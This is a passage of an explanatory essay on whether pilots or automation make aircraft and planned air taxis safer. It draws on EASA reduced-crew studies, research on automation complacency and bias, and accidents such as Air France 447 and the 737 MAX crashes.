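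The sum also doesn't show whether a machine could have intervened instead. Pilots deal with many malfunctions by following a checklist, which somebody could write only because they foresaw the failure. Programmers could in principle automate a lot of those steps. So most of the 157,000 interventions may not have involved the unforeseen situations in which people are supposed to be at their best.

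The comparison also counts successes and errors differently. It includes every time pilots managed a malfunction, but only the errors that contributed to an accident. Pilots make many more errors that they or their colleagues catch, or that turn out not to matter, so the comparison may overstate their contribution. But it may also understate their contribution, because it leaves out everything they do about storms, other traffic and confusing instructions.

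The same figures can be put to better use by asking how good a machine would have to be to replace the pilots. Assume, generously, that the machine eliminates every human-error accident and makes no new kinds of error. Over 629,000 flights it then saves 0.8 of an accident. But it also has to deal with 125,800 malfunctions, and if it turns more than 0.8 of those into accidents, flying has become more dangerous. How hard that is depends on how many of the malfunctions were dangerous in the first place:

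| Share of malfunctions that would cause an accident if left alone | Dangerous malfunctions in 629,000 flights | Share of these the machine can get wrong and still break even |
|---|---|---|
| All of them | 125,800 | 1 in 157,250 |
| 1 in 100 | 1,258 | about 1 in 1,570 |
| 1 in 10,000 | about 13 | about 1 in 16 |

The shares in the left-hand column are invented because nobody has measured the real one. The machine has to be almost perfect if every malfunction is dangerous, but a fairly mediocre one would be good enough if only one in 10,000 is. The 157,000 figure is compatible with either, so it cannot support the pilots' case by itself. To learn more, researchers would need to sample real malfunctions, judge what would have happened if the crew had done nothing, and then run the same malfunctions with the automation in charge.

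### Two emergencies that went beyond the checklists

Two airline flights are the usual examples of pilots saving an aircraft in a situation that nobody had prepared them for.

On November 4, 2010, an engine on Qantas Flight 32, an Airbus A380 with 469 people aboard, burst a few minutes after take-off from Singapore. Pieces of it tore through the wing and damaged the fuel, hydraulic and electrical systems. The monitoring computer showed the crew dozens of warnings, many with a procedure attached, and they spent about 50 minutes working through them. They decided against the procedures that involved moving fuel between tanks because they could not trust the damaged fuel system. The program for calculating the landing distance gave them no answer, so they revised what they had entered and tried again. It then calculated that they could stop with about 100 metres to spare on a four-kilometre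 runway. They landed, and nobody was hurt.

This supports the claim that people handle unforeseen situations well. The procedures made sense for single failures, but the crew recognised that some were wrong for this aircraft in its condition. Software that followed the procedures strictly might have pumped fuel into a leaking wing.

However, there were five pilots in the cockpit that day, because two extra captains were on board for a routine check of the flight's captain. Most airliners have two pilots, and a typical piloted air taxi will have one. A developer could also point out that the crew spent much of the 50 minutes reading and discussing messages. A computer connected directly to the sensors would not have to read anything, although it would still need a way to tell which sensors were reliable.

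The pilots of US Airways Flight 1549 had far less time. On January 15, 2009, the Airbus A320 hit a flock of geese shortly after leaving LaGuardia Airport in New York and lost nearly all thrust from both engines at less than 3,000 feet. The captain, Chesley Sullenberger, took over the controls, decided he could not safely reach a runway, and landed on the Hudson River about three and a half minutes after the birds struck. All 155 people survived. The checklist for losing both engines was written for failures at cruising altitude, and the crew had time for only part of it. Sullenberger switched on the auxiliary power unit, a small generator in the tail, well before that step in the checklist, which helped keep the flight computers running. Those computers then stopped the aircraft from stalling as he held its nose up for the landing, so the rescue was partly due to automation.

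Investigators later had pilots try the same emergency in a simulator. Those who turned back towards an airport immediately reached a runway in about half of their attempts. A pilot who waited 35 seconds, to allow for the time a real crew needs to understand what has happened, did not reach one. Both sides can use this result. A computer that constantly calculated how far the aircraft could glide would not need the 35 seconds, and it might have got everyone back to LaGuardia. But a turn over Manhattan with roughly even odds of reaching the runway is very dangerous, and a computer programmed to consider only runways would not have chosen the river. Rutten and colleagues describe systems already in some small aircraft that help a pilot reach an airport within range after an engine fails. After Flight 1549, designers could easily add rivers to the landing sites these systems consider.

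The developers' best reply to both cases is that after an unforeseen emergency, engineers can update every aircraft in the fleet to handle that kind of emergency. This is a good reply if most emergencies resemble earlier ones, but it is weaker for an aircraft such as an eVTOL, which has many new kinds of parts and hardly any history of failures to learn from.

These two flights are famous because they ended well, and crews have also lost flyable aircraft after a surprise. The two successes prove that people can improvise in an emergency, but we can't tell from them how often people manage it, or how often a machine would. Rutten and colleagues assert that current automation lacks the critical thinking a trained pilot brings to emergencies, but they cite no experiment comparing the two. For now, the claim that people handle the unforeseen better than machines rests mostly on cases like these,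 and on the fact that airliners have always had pilots to do it.

### What happened when EASA's researchers removed one pilot

Nobody has run a large trial of airliners without pilots. The closest thing to an official test is a study of a smaller change, which EASA commissioned from a group led by the Royal Netherlands Aerospace Centre. Aircraft manufacturers have proposed that, on long flights, one pilot could fly the cruise alone while the other slept, so that airlines could carry fewer pilots. The group examined whether single-pilot cruise could offer an equivalent level of safety, meaning that it would be at least as safe as cruise with two pilots on duty.

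Rutten, Niedermeier and Buch (2025), in *Nominal and Failure Condition Simulator Studies*, put nine crews through two emergencies each in an Airbus A350 simulator in Munich. In both emergencies, the captain had left the cockpit for a simulated rest and a first officer flew alone. The first officer could call the captain back at any time, and the captain would arrive about two minutes later. For the first 15 minutes after the call, the captain was supposed to only observe and catch up, to allow for grogginess after waking.

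In one scenario, a passenger fell ill on a flight from Frankfurt to Buenos Aires while the aircraft was off the coast of Portugal. The cabin crew called the cockpit four times, reporting that the passenger had a problem, then was unconscious, then seemed stable, and finally was having a heart attack and needed a hospital. Four of the nine first officers called the captain back after the first or second report, and the other five waited for the last. Several pilots said afterwards that in real life they would have felt pressure not to wake a captain for nothing.

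One of the first officers who waited turned towards Lisbon, overlooking that strong crosswinds had closed the airport. He realised his mistake only after the captain had returned and they were reviewing the decision together. They diverted to Faro instead, losing a few minutes.

This is the study's clearest example of a second pilot being useful, although the captain did not spot the error at a glance and seems to have asked for a route to Lisbon at first too. The first officer found the mistake himself while explaining his reasoning to the captain. A computer could easily catch this kind of mistake by comparing the chosen airport with a list of closed ones, and several pilots in the experiment asked for a system that would suggest diversion airports. The episode is good evidence that a lone pilot needs something to check their decisions, but it gives little reason to think the check has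 to come from a person.

The other emergency was a double hydraulic failure over the North Atlantic, between Scotland and Iceland. The first officers all completed the emergency checklists correctly, but most found it demanding. Their median rating for mental effort while alone was 7.9 out of 10, compared with 3.0 for the sick passenger, though two rated it 10 and two rated it zero. Pilots credited the A350's automation with making the failure manageable and said it would have been much harder in an older Airbus. One first officer switched off the autopilot by accident, but a warning alerted him and he switched it back on.

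Having a second pilot did not guarantee a good decision. Three crews left reverse thrust out of their landing calculations, although it was still working. Their calculations therefore ruled out all the nearby runways and left London as the only option, about an hour further away, even though the aircraft's instructions were to land as soon as possible. The researchers could not establish whether the crews had forgotten about reverse thrust or had left it out as a safety margin.

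Rutten and colleagues report in their summary that lone pilots decided to divert eight times in 18 runs, and that the two-pilot crews later changed four of those decisions. Their accounts of the separate emergencies add up to only six decisions to divert, two of which were changed. Both sets of numbers are too small to give a reliable rate, and a changed decision was not necessarily a bad one.

The captains in the Munich experiment had been in a briefing room or a coffee bar, so it could not show what happens when one pilot has really been asleep. Rutten, Fischer and colleagues (2025, *Ancillary Report on Task 4 “Duration of sleep inertia”*) studied this in an Airbus A320 simulator in Braunschweig. The pilots arrived at three in the morning, having slept less than four hours on average. At half past six the first officer went to sleep in the cockpit seat while the captain flew alone.

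For three crews, the destination airport closed after 67 minutes, so the captain had to wake the first officer. An engine caught fire three minutes later. Two other crews completed the full two and a half hours and had the same fire 40 minutes afterwards, when both pilots were properly awake. On average, the newly woken crews pressed the fire button after 1.0 minutes and released the first extinguisher after 1.2 minutes, compared with 0.9 and 1.0 minutes for the other crews. The researchers saw no real difference in the speed of these key actions. The woken crews took longer to clear the fire warning from the display, but that step was not urgent.

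The experiment does not establish that waking up suddenly is harmless. One of the three woken pilots did not think he was fit to help, and his captain had to do both jobs. The sleepers whose brain activity the researchers could record had woken from light sleep, which tends to leave people less groggy than waking from deep sleep. The experiment measured speed, but grogginess generally affects accuracy more. The researchers had hoped that ten crews would each do the test both ways, but after ten months they had recruited five, too few to check for statistical significance.

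The pilot flying alone may have been as much of a worry as the one asleep. Four of the five captains reported high fatigue while flying alone, and several pilots thought they had briefly nodded off. The pilots had no coffee or food during the simulation, which would have made their fatigue worse. One pilot suggested that in an emergency, a bored and exhausted lone pilot could be a bigger problem than a colleague who had just woken up.

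Rutten, Zon and Roelen (2025), in *Final report on risk assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs*, combined these experiments with interviews, a large survey and earlier research. ("eMCO" is the industry's abbreviation for single-pilot cruise, and "SiPO" means a single pilot for the whole flight.) Much of their case concerns what happens if the lone pilot is incapacitated. In a 1971 simulation, pilots took an average of 90 seconds to notice that a colleague had become subtly incapacitated, with a range from 30 seconds to four minutes. Even so, Rutten and colleagues found no instrument that could detect every kind of incapacitation as reliably as a person in the next seat, who can notice sweating or odd behaviour and ask if something is wrong. A system that monitors for strange control inputs is of little use in cruise, when a healthy pilot may not touch the controls for a long time.

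The sleeping pilot has to be able to take over once the alarm goes off. Earlier research suggests that grogginess after waking can last up to 35 minutes. Pilots who said they would recover faster in an emergency may be right, but people are poor judges of their own grogginess. In the Munich experiment, most captains began helping before their 15 minutes were up, so in a real emergency captains may break a rule that keeps them away from the controls while they are groggy. A loss of cabin pressure would be worse, because at 35,000 feet people can act usefully for only about 15 to 30 seconds without oxygen. In that time the sleeper would have to wake up, understand the problem and put on a mask.

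The lone pilot also has to stay strapped in for two and a half hours, but healthy pilots go to the toilet about once every two hours.

Rutten and colleagues concluded that an equivalent level of safety "can currently not be demonstrated". EASA repeated this conclusion but limited it to current cockpit designs and the scope of the research. The agency now wants manufacturers to develop better cockpit technology and prove it on flights with two pilots before anyone reconsiders removing one. FLYER reported that the European Cockpit Association took this to mean that plans for single-pilot airliners had stalled for the time being.

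The study failed to show that flying with a lone pilot is safe, but that does not prove it is dangerous. The main gap was that the manufacturers would not give details of the systems they had in mind for supporting a lone pilot, such as the one for detecting incapacitation. The experiments therefore tested existing cockpits with one pilot missing, rather than the proposed cockpits, in which new equipment would do some of that pilot's work. EASA was right to refuse permission on this evidence, since the burden of proof lay with those who wanted the change. But the study does not rule out the possibility that better equipment could replace the second pilot, because the experiments did not include any.

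### How much of this applies to air taxis

The findings on grogginess and toilet breaks don't apply to air taxis, because a 20-minute flight across a city is too short for a pilot to sleep or need a break. The findings on cross-checking between two pilots mostly don't apply either, because Joby and Archer have designed their air taxis for one pilot. Removing that pilot takes away a different kind of protection from the one EASA's researchers studied.

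European regulators already allow a single pilot to carry paying passengers in some small aircraft. In their report on single-pilot flying, Rutten and colleagues say this is partly because fewer people would die in a crash. That justifies accepting more risk per flight, but it doesn't show that one pilot is as safe as two.

Pilot incapacitation matters more in an air taxi than in an airliner. Rutten and colleagues cite American accident data from 1980 to 1989. Charter and similar on-demand flights had 32 cases of pilot incapacitation and 32 deaths, and all the deaths were on single-pilot flights. Scheduled airlines had 51 cases, and in every one the other pilot landed safely. The figures are old and come from accident records, which would probably not include a lone pilot who felt faint and recovered, but these limitations do not easily explain the contrast. Incapacitation is most dangerous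 close to the ground, where there is little time for anyone or anything to take over, and air taxis will spend most of their time fairly low.

An air taxi company could protect passengers from a pilot's collapse by adding a second pilot, but that would be very expensive on an aircraft with four or five seats. The alternative is automation that can take over and land. Some small aircraft already have an emergency system like this, which a passenger can start by pressing a button. Rutten and colleagues argue that an airliner that has to survive the loss of its only pilot at any moment must be able to fly itself. A piloted air taxi that met the same standard would contain much of the equipment of a pilotless one.

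The pilot would then be there mainly for emergencies that the automation could not handle, and these may be over quickly. The Qantas crew had enough fuel for a long discussion, but an air taxi flying on a battery may have only minutes. That leaves less time for the careful reasoning that saved the A380, and favours whichever of pilot or computer reacts correctly first. On the other hand, an air taxi will be a new type of aircraft flying low over people and buildings, and its designers will surely have missed some of the ways it can fail.

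Neither the 80% figure nor the 157,000 figure shows whether pilots would prevent more accidents than they cause in air taxis, which have no accident record yet. The 80% figure comes largely from different kinds of pilots and aircraft, and the 157,000 figure comes from airliners with two pilots and decades of refinement. A pilot on board would make an air taxi safer if they corrected the automation's failures more often than they interfered with it when it was working properly. This is difficult because a pilot who spends nearly every flight monitoring automation that works will get little practice at flying and may not be paying attention when it fails.

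## Whether a person can supervise a machine that rarely fails

Suppose an automated air taxi needs human help once in every 10,000 flights, and its supervisor watches ten flights a day, 220 days a year. The supervisor will have to act about once every four and a half years. If engineers then make the aircraft ten times more reliable, about half of all supervisors will work for 30 years without having to act. These figures are invented, but they illustrate a serious objection to human oversight, which is that supervisors get less practice and have less reason to pay attention as the machine improves.

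### The ironies of automation

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) is the classic account of this problem. Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, wrote mainly about industrial control rooms, with some examples from cockpits.

Her argument starts with a designer who thinks people are unreliable and wants to remove them. But designers also make mistakes, which operators then have to deal with. Designers also can't automate tasks they don't understand, so the operator is left with the remaining work, usually watching the machine and taking over when it goes wrong.

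Taking over requires skill at the controls. A practised operator brings a process to a new level smoothly, with few actions, while a beginner makes it swing back and forth around the target. Skills, especially timing, fade without use, so an experienced operator who has spent years monitoring may handle the controls like a beginner. They will also struggle to tell whether an odd response comes from a fault or from their own clumsiness. Yet people usually have to take over after something has gone wrong, when they need better than average skills.

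Knowledge fades as well. Bainbridge thought that people learn how a process behaves by controlling it and seeing the results, and that classroom teaching is a poor substitute. In 1983, automated plants still had operators who had learned by running a process manually, and she doubted that the next generation would have the same skills. Air taxi companies could face the same problem, since their first supervisors may be former pilots but later ones may never have flown an aircraft.

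Operators also need to know the current state of the system they supervise. Bainbridge noted that people who controlled plants by hand would come in 15 to 30 minutes before a shift to get a feel for the process. A supervisor who responds to an alarm doesn't get that time to prepare.

Citing laboratory studies, Bainbridge wrote that even highly motivated people can't keep their attention on a display for more than about half an hour if little happens on it. An alarm can alert them to a problem, but someone still has to notice if the alarm fails. Making people write down the readings doesn't ensure that they pay attention, because they can copy numbers without taking them in.

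Bainbridge's last point, and the hardest to answer, is that the person monitoring a computer has "an impossible task". Companies install a computer because it makes certain decisions better than a person can. The person can't check those decisions one by one as they happen, and can only judge whether they seem acceptable. But if human judgement was not good enough to make the decisions, it may not be good enough to approve them.

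"Impossible" is too strong for some errors. Recognising a bad result is often easier than producing a good one. A passenger who can't fly, for example, can still see that the aircraft is heading for a building. Her point is more convincing for subtle errors, such as a slightly wrong estimate of remaining battery power.

Later evidence also complicates what she wrote about skill. In 2014 Stephen Casner and colleagues published a study of 16 airline pilots who flew a Boeing 747 simulator with varying amounts of automation. The pilots' handling of the controls and scanning of the instruments were mostly intact, even if they rarely practised. They had more trouble with the thinking that manual flying requires, such as keeping track of their position without a map display or recognising that an instrument had failed. Losing these skills may be worse for a supervisor on the ground, who must work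 out what has gone wrong but doesn't need to be skilled at handling the controls.

Bainbridge thought that the most successful automated systems might need the most spending on operator training, because their operators get so little practice at work. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) extends her argument to training, procedures and design. Engineers tend to treat variation in how people work as a liability, but few of the usual engineering solutions would work unless people adapted them.

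### Four ways of failing to supervise

Complacency means checking a machine too little because it usually works. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) produced the first experimental evidence that it affects performance. In a flight simulation, 24 non-pilots steered, managed fuel and watched an automated system for failures. The system's reliability stayed constant for some and varied for others. After about 20 minutes, the constant-reliability group was catching roughly a third of the failures, compared with roughly four-fifths in the other group.

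However, people who only had to watch the automation detected its failures very well, whether or not its reliability varied. This suggests that complacency depends partly on where busy people direct their attention, which is a concern for plans to give one supervisor several aircraft. The experiment doesn't show that a supervisor with a single aircraft would stay alert, because failures were far more frequent than they would be in an approved aircraft. The lone captains in EASA's reduced-crew study sometimes nodded off with only one aircraft to fly.

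Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a machine's advice instead of checking for oneself. It leads people to miss problems that the machine doesn't point out, or to follow its advice when other evidence shows that it is wrong. Linda Skitka and colleagues tested for both errors in 1999, using students in a simulated flight task. When a usually reliable computer aid failed to mention certain events, the students responded correctly to 59% of them, compared with 97% without the aid. They also followed the aid's wrong advice about two-thirds of the time, although the instruments contradicted it and they had been told that the instruments were always right. Professional pilots would probably do better than students, but the students had no long experience of reliable automation to make them trust the aid.

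People can also misunderstand what the automation is doing. An autopilot has many modes, and the same control can have a different effect in each. Nadine Sarter and colleagues tracked the eyes of 20 Boeing 747 pilots during a difficult simulated flight. The pilots watched their speed and height closely, but often missed automatic changes of mode, or saw the new mode on the display without working out what it would do. An aircraft can then climb or slow down when the crew does not expect it to.

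The fourth problem is delay in taking over, and most of the research on it concerns cars. Bo Zhang and colleagues combined 129 studies and found that drivers took a little under three seconds on average to take back control from automation. Drivers were slower if they had been holding a phone or looking at something else. Automation encourages such distractions. According to *Effects of adaptive cruise control and highly automated driving* (2014), a review of many experiments, drivers of highly automated cars completed about two and a half times as many tasks on an in-car screen as people driving manually. Their awareness of the road got worse when they did other things, but could improve if they were motivated or instructed to look out for objects.

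Three seconds is also only the time it takes to grab the wheel or press a pedal. A driver can see the road and stop, whereas a pilot may first have to work out which instruments are correct. Even in cars, the effects of partial automation vary. In *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement*, Vasta and Biondi (2025) note that some earlier studies found unsuitable levels of mental workload, while others found about the same workload as in manual driving.

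### More automation and worse recovery

Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues defend a general version of the objection in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*. They call it the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall harder. More automation improves performance while it works, but makes performance worse when it fails.

Their evidence is a 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments, each of which compared at least two degrees of automation. It measured the relationship between automation and performance as a correlation from −1 (more automation always goes with worse performance) to 1 (always better). The average was 0.51 for routine performance and −0.34 for performance after the automation broke down and people had to do the task by hand. People with more automation also tended to know less about what was going on, although the results varied between experiments.

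The biggest change seemed to come when the machine went from analysing a situation to choosing what to do about it. In the six experiments that included this step, the correlations were 0.68 for routine work and −0.90 for recovery. Only two of the six seem to have contributed a result on recovery, so the −0.90 is much less reliable than it looks, and most of the 18 experiments used students. If the finding holds, it would be a good reason to let people keep making the decisions, even if a computer could make them.

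Jamieson and Skraaning (2019), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, therefore tested the idea on expert operators in a full-scale nuclear power plant simulator. The operators ran test procedures by hand or with one of three degrees of automation. They were no worse at dealing with a fault when they had more automation, and Jamieson and Skraaning concluded that the lumberjack effect had little to offer designers of complex systems.

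Wickens and colleagues replied that the experiment had tested the wrong kind of failure. A valve in the plant stuck while the automation kept working, but the lumberjack effect occurs when the automation stops working or gives bad advice. They also pointed out that the operators reported feeling more out of the loop with more automation. This is a good reply, but it doesn't show that the effect is as large among professionals as among students, which Wickens and colleagues accept is still an open question.

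### Air France Flight 447

On June 1, 2009, an Air France Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris crashed into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. The French accident investigation bureau, the BEA, published its final report in 2012. The accident is a useful test of the ironies of automation because the initial fault was minor and lasted about a minute.

The aircraft was cruising at 35,000 feet at night, with the autopilot on. The captain had gone to rest, leaving two copilots in the cockpit. Ice crystals then blocked the tubes that measure airspeed, and the speed on the left-hand display dropped from about 275 knots to 60. The autopilot could not work without a reliable speed, so it disconnected, and then the automatic control of engine power disconnected too.

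The aircraft was already difficult to fly when the copilots took over. It was close to its altitude and low-speed limits, and the engines were producing slightly less power than it needed to stay level. The flight computers had switched to a backup mode that no longer prevented a stall. In a stall, the wing meets the air at too steep an angle and loses much of its lift, and the pilot must lower the nose to recover. The roll controls also responded differently than usual, and within two seconds the aircraft had rolled more than eight degrees to the right.

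The copilot at the controls reacted with large movements. He swung the stick from side to side to level the wings, much like Bainbridge's unpractised operator, and pulled the nose up. The aircraft climbed steeply and lost speed.

| Time since the autopilot disconnected | What happened |
|---|---|
| 5 seconds | A stall warning sounded briefly |
| 11 seconds | The other copilot said "we've lost the speeds" |
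| 31 seconds | The left-hand speed display became correct again |
| 46 seconds | The stall warning came back and sounded for 54 seconds |
| 1 minute 37 seconds | The captain returned to the cockpit |
| 4 minutes 23 seconds | The recordings ended |

The crew had less than a minute before the aircraft left the conditions in which it could fly safely. They kept raising the nose after the stall warning, and neither copilot ever mentioned it.

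Information was the first of the five conditions for real control to fail. The computers had detected that the speeds disagreed, but no message reported this to the crew. The screen instead showed a changing list of consequences, such as the loss of automatic power. An altitude alert sounded for 34 of the first 46 seconds. The crossbars that show pilots where to point the nose disappeared and came back in a new mode that directed a climb, and the crew never remarked on the change. The stall warning was also misleading, because it stopped whenever the measured speed fell below 60 knots. Later in the descent, lowering the nose was the right action, but it seemed to cause the problem because it made the warning start again.

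The copilots also lacked the skills they needed. Neither had trained in flying by hand at high altitude. Both had practised handling unreliable speed readings in a simulator a few months earlier, but they knew roughly what to expect, and the exercise did not include the many messages.

The crew could probably have held the nose and engine power steady within a few seconds, without needing to understand the fault. They did not have time to work out its cause from scratch while the aircraft was climbing.

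The control surfaces and engines responded to the pilots throughout. The copilots also had the authority to act, although the captain had not clearly said which of them was in charge. Working controls and the legal right to command were therefore not enough to save the aircraft.

This crew was not unusually careless. The BEA studied earlier flights that had lost their speed readings in cruise, and found that those crews had not used the emergency manoeuvre either. Many had dismissed the stall warning as false. Unlike this crew, they had stayed close to their flight paths until the readings came back.

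A developer might argue that the accident is a reason to remove the pilot. The autopilot was designed to disconnect and hand over control, which works only if someone is there to take over. Without a pilot, engineers would have had to design the aircraft to fly without a speed reading, perhaps by holding a suitable nose angle and engine power. This argument is strong where engineers have foreseen the failure. They had foreseen this one, but they wrote a procedure for people to follow instead of automating the response.

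### Whether pairs do better than the better partner

In 2024 Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues combined 106 experiments to test whether people and AI, which have different weaknesses, do better together than either does alone. On average the pairs did better than people alone, but slightly worse than whichever partner was better by itself. When the person was the better partner, the pair tended to do better than the person alone. When the AI was better, the pair tended to do worse than the AI alone. Pairs did worse at making decisions than at creating things such as text.

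A likely explanation is that people can't reliably tell when the machine is wrong. If they are worse at the task than the machine, many of their corrections will be mistakes. This is Bainbridge's last irony again, and it suggests supervisors should not routinely second-guess an aircraft that flies better than they do.

But these experiments mostly measured average accuracy on tasks such as classifying images or spotting fake reviews. A supervisor's value would lie in preventing rare disasters, which hardly affect an average. The people and machines also usually worked on the same task from much the same information, whereas a supervisor may know things the aircraft doesn't, for example that police have closed the landing site.

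Research on pilots is closer to the question, but has mostly compared different kinds of help. Zelun Tony Zhang and colleagues had 32 professional pilots decide where to divert in realistic scenarios. One kind of AI support recommended an airport, while another gave pilots relevant information throughout the flight so that they could work towards a decision themselves. This continuous support helped them consider things the system had no information about, and they decided faster when it also included recommendations. The study did not test whether a pilot and an AI would choose better airports than the AI alone.

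### Possible remedies

In their joint position paper, *Artificial Intelligence in civil aviation*, the European and international pilots' associations (ECA and IFALPA) call for "calibrated trust", by which they mean trust in proportion to what a system can and can't do. People waste good automation if they trust it too little, and stop checking it if they trust it too much.

People can't learn from experience how much to trust a machine that rarely fails. A machine that fails once in 10,000 flights has about a 60% chance of completing 5,000 without a failure, while one that fails once in a million will almost certainly do so. After 5,000 good flights, a supervisor has little idea which kind they are watching. Even with the less reliable machine, they would be right to expect the next flight to go well, so they need a way to tell which flights deserve less trust.

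A good display might tell pilots what the automation is doing and why. ECA and IFALPA want an AI system to show the pilot several options, with its reasoning and its confidence in each. The pilot would then choose one and start the action. Yamac Sagirli, Zhao and Wang (2024), in *Human-Computer Interaction and Human-AI Collaboration in Advanced Air Mobility*, similarly argue that an air taxi should explain its manoeuvres once the pilot becomes mainly a supervisor. On Flight 447, the computers had detected that the speeds were unreliable, and a message on the display would have told the crew.

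Evidence that such displays help is limited. NASA teaches engineers that transparent automation can reduce the problems that follow a failure, but the 2014 meta-analysis found no benefit from clearer displays, possibly because it had too few studies to detect one. If a machine's assessment of the situation is wrong, the confidence figure it displays may be wrong too. Bainbridge thought that automatic systems should fail obviously, which is easier to arrange for a broken sensor than for a neural network that has misread a picture.

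Manual-flying practice is the most traditional remedy. The BEA recommended regular, compulsory exercises in handling an approaching stall by hand, including at high altitude. Bainbridge suggested letting operators take the controls briefly in each shift, or practise in a simulator if that was impractical. Such practice should help with familiar failures, but surprise is harder to prepare for because trainees in a simulator know that something is about to go wrong. Nobody can rehearse an unknown fault, so Bainbridge wanted training to teach general ways of solving problems. Casner's results suggest that pilots should also practise keeping track of the flight without the automation's help. A supervisor with no flight controls could practise this too.

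Supervisors could also practice on simulated emergencies during ordinary work, as long as nobody diverted a real aircraft because of one. Airport security software similarly inserts pictures of weapons into X-ray images of real bags to keep screeners alert. Bainbridge warned against making the computer itself fail more often, since operators would stop trusting it.

The remedy with the best direct evidence is to give people something to do. In *Task partitioning effects in semi-automated human-machine system performance* (2014), a computer found and identified targets in a simulated military flight. People responded faster on a separate monitoring task when they kept the final decision to fire than when the computer did everything. In *Effects of Shifts in the Level of Automation on Operator Performance*, Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues discuss adaptive automation, a more flexible approach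 in which tasks move between person and machine during a flight. Parasuraman and two colleagues tested a version of it in 1996. People who took over an automated monitoring task for ten minutes caught more of the automation's failures after handing it back.

Both experiments lasted hours at most, so they can't show that the benefit would last through years of uneventful shifts. If the machine is better at a task, giving that task to a person also makes ordinary flights slightly worse in order to make rare failures more survivable. An air taxi company could limit this effect by giving supervisors work in which mistakes do little harm, such as choosing between two equally safe routes, but people may not stay alert for decisions that don't matter.

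### What a poor supervisor is worth

Even an inattentive supervisor can be better than none. If an aircraft makes a potentially fatal error once in 100,000 flights and its supervisor catches only a third of these errors, there would be two accidents in 300,000 flights instead of three. But the supervisor would cancel out this benefit by causing just one accident in those flights through interfering with an aircraft that was working properly.

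The greater danger is that designers will count on much better supervision than they get. If the company had assumed that its supervisor would catch 99% of the errors, it would have expected 0.03 accidents over those flights, but the real number would be nearly 70 times as high. The company might also have fixed the aircraft's faults sooner if it had not believed that the supervisor would catch them.

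Before Flight 447 crashed, the airline, the manufacturer and the regulators all knew that ice crystals could block the speed sensors. The BEA found that they considered the risk under control partly because crews had a procedure for it, even though crews were not using the procedure. EASA had decided not to require airlines to replace the sensors. Air France fitted the new type to the first of its aircraft on May 30, 2009, the day before Flight 447 took off.

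Oversight of this sort is written into the manual and reassures everyone, but it does little to stop an accident. This is a reason to test supervision under realistic conditions, but it doesn't show that all supervision is useless. The crews of Qantas Flight 32 and US Airways Flight 1549 had spent their careers with reliable automation, and they still acted well when the automation could not solve the problem.

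EASA similarly warns that having a human "in the loop" is not enough, and it recognises that people may trust AI too much or too little. It also proposes that an AI tool used by an aviation organisation may not need formal approval if someone fully and independently verifies its output, but does need approval if people rely on the output without that check. By the same reasoning, a company could count the supervisor of a self-flying air taxi as a safeguard only after showing that supervisors catch real failures in time. Until then, the aircraft would have to be safe enough to fly without supervision.

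## Who has the last word when pilot and machine disagree

Alert, skilled and well-informed pilots will still sometimes disagree with an aircraft's computers. Designers must decide in advance whose choice takes effect, because the disagreement may last only seconds. Pilots' associations want the pilot's choice to take effect every time. Airliners and fighter jets in service let pilots override some systems but not others, so there is some evidence of how each arrangement works.

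### What the pilots' associations want

ECA and IFALPA want pilots to choose among an AI system's options, start every action themselves, and be able to override any automation that acts on the system's output. IFALPA also says pilots must be able to instantly override or disengage any automatic system that influences the aircraft's path, speed or energy.

The power to start an action is different from the power to stop it. An emergency system that lands the aircraft after its pilot collapses has to start without the pilot's consent, but a pilot who recovers could still switch it off. Such a system would comply with a rule that pilots must be able to stop every action, but not with a rule that they must start every action.

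The European Cockpit Association's *Safeguarding Pilot Authority as a Cornerstone of Air Transport Safety* (2025) calls pilots the "safety conscience" of air transport. It argues that automated systems often fail in new or ambiguous situations, and that an independent pilot can put safety ahead of commercial pressure. A captain can refuse to take off into a storm even if the airline wants to keep to its schedule, whereas a computer applies whatever priorities a company gave it. But the association also says that economic pressure and fear of litigation can weaken a pilot's judgement, so pilots are only partly independent.

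ECA and IFALPA also argue that as long as pilots are accountable for the outcome, they should have control to match. If pilots shared decisions with an AI system, some might act to protect themselves from blame, for example by accepting a doubtful recommendation because it would be easier to defend afterwards. This is a good reason to keep control and accountability together, but a manufacturer could also keep them together by accepting liability for what its machine decides.

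### Limits that pilots cannot exceed

Flight envelope protection is software that keeps an aircraft within safe limits, for example by preventing a stall or a very steep bank. It acts when the aircraft gets close to a limit, whatever the pilot is doing with the controls. On modern Airbus airliners, a pilot who pulls the stick all the way back gets the steepest angle the software allows. In normal operation, the pilot can't cancel the limit except by switching off some of the equipment that supplies the computers with data. On the Boeing 777 and 787, the controls become heavier near a limit, but a pilot who pushes or pulls hard enough can exceed it.

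Airbus has not let pilots completely override the flight computers since the A320 entered service in 1988. This limit helped Sullenberger when he landed on the Hudson.

The limits depend on accurate data. On October 7, 2008, a Qantas A330 was cruising towards Perth when one of its three air data units began sending false readings. The flight computers responded as if the nose were dangerously high and pushed it down, twice. The crew could see that the nose had not been too high, but when the captain pulled back on the stick, it seemed at first to have no effect. The sudden drops injured at least 119 people, many of whom hit the ceiling.

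A limiter can also act unexpectedly without a sensor fault. The FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; Embraer S.A* concerns Embraer's newest regional jets, whose limiter may engage in certain vertical gusts. Simulations, analysis and an incident in service revealed the problem. The FAA responded by changing the limitations in the flight manual.

One solution is for the computers to drop their limits when their data conflict, as they do on Airbus aircraft. But this gives pilots full authority when their own instruments are least reliable. It happened on Air France Flight 447, and the crew then stalled the aircraft.

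### The Boeing 737 MAX

The Boeing 737 MAX accidents are the usual example of a machine overriding its pilots. A Lion Air flight crashed off Indonesia in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight crashed near Addis Ababa in March 2019, killing 346 people in total. In both cases a sensor falsely showed that the nose was too high. Software called MCAS, which relied on that one sensor, then moved the horizontal part of the tail to push the nose down. If the pilots moved it back, MCAS started again a few seconds later.

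Pilots could override MCAS. Thumb switches on the control column reversed its nose-down movement, and two other switches cut power to the motor that moved the stabilizer. On the Lion Air aircraft's last flight before the crash, another crew had the same fault, cut the power and landed safely. The next day's captain used the thumb switches more than 20 times but never cut the power. He did not know that MCAS existed, because Boeing had left it out of the pilots' manual.

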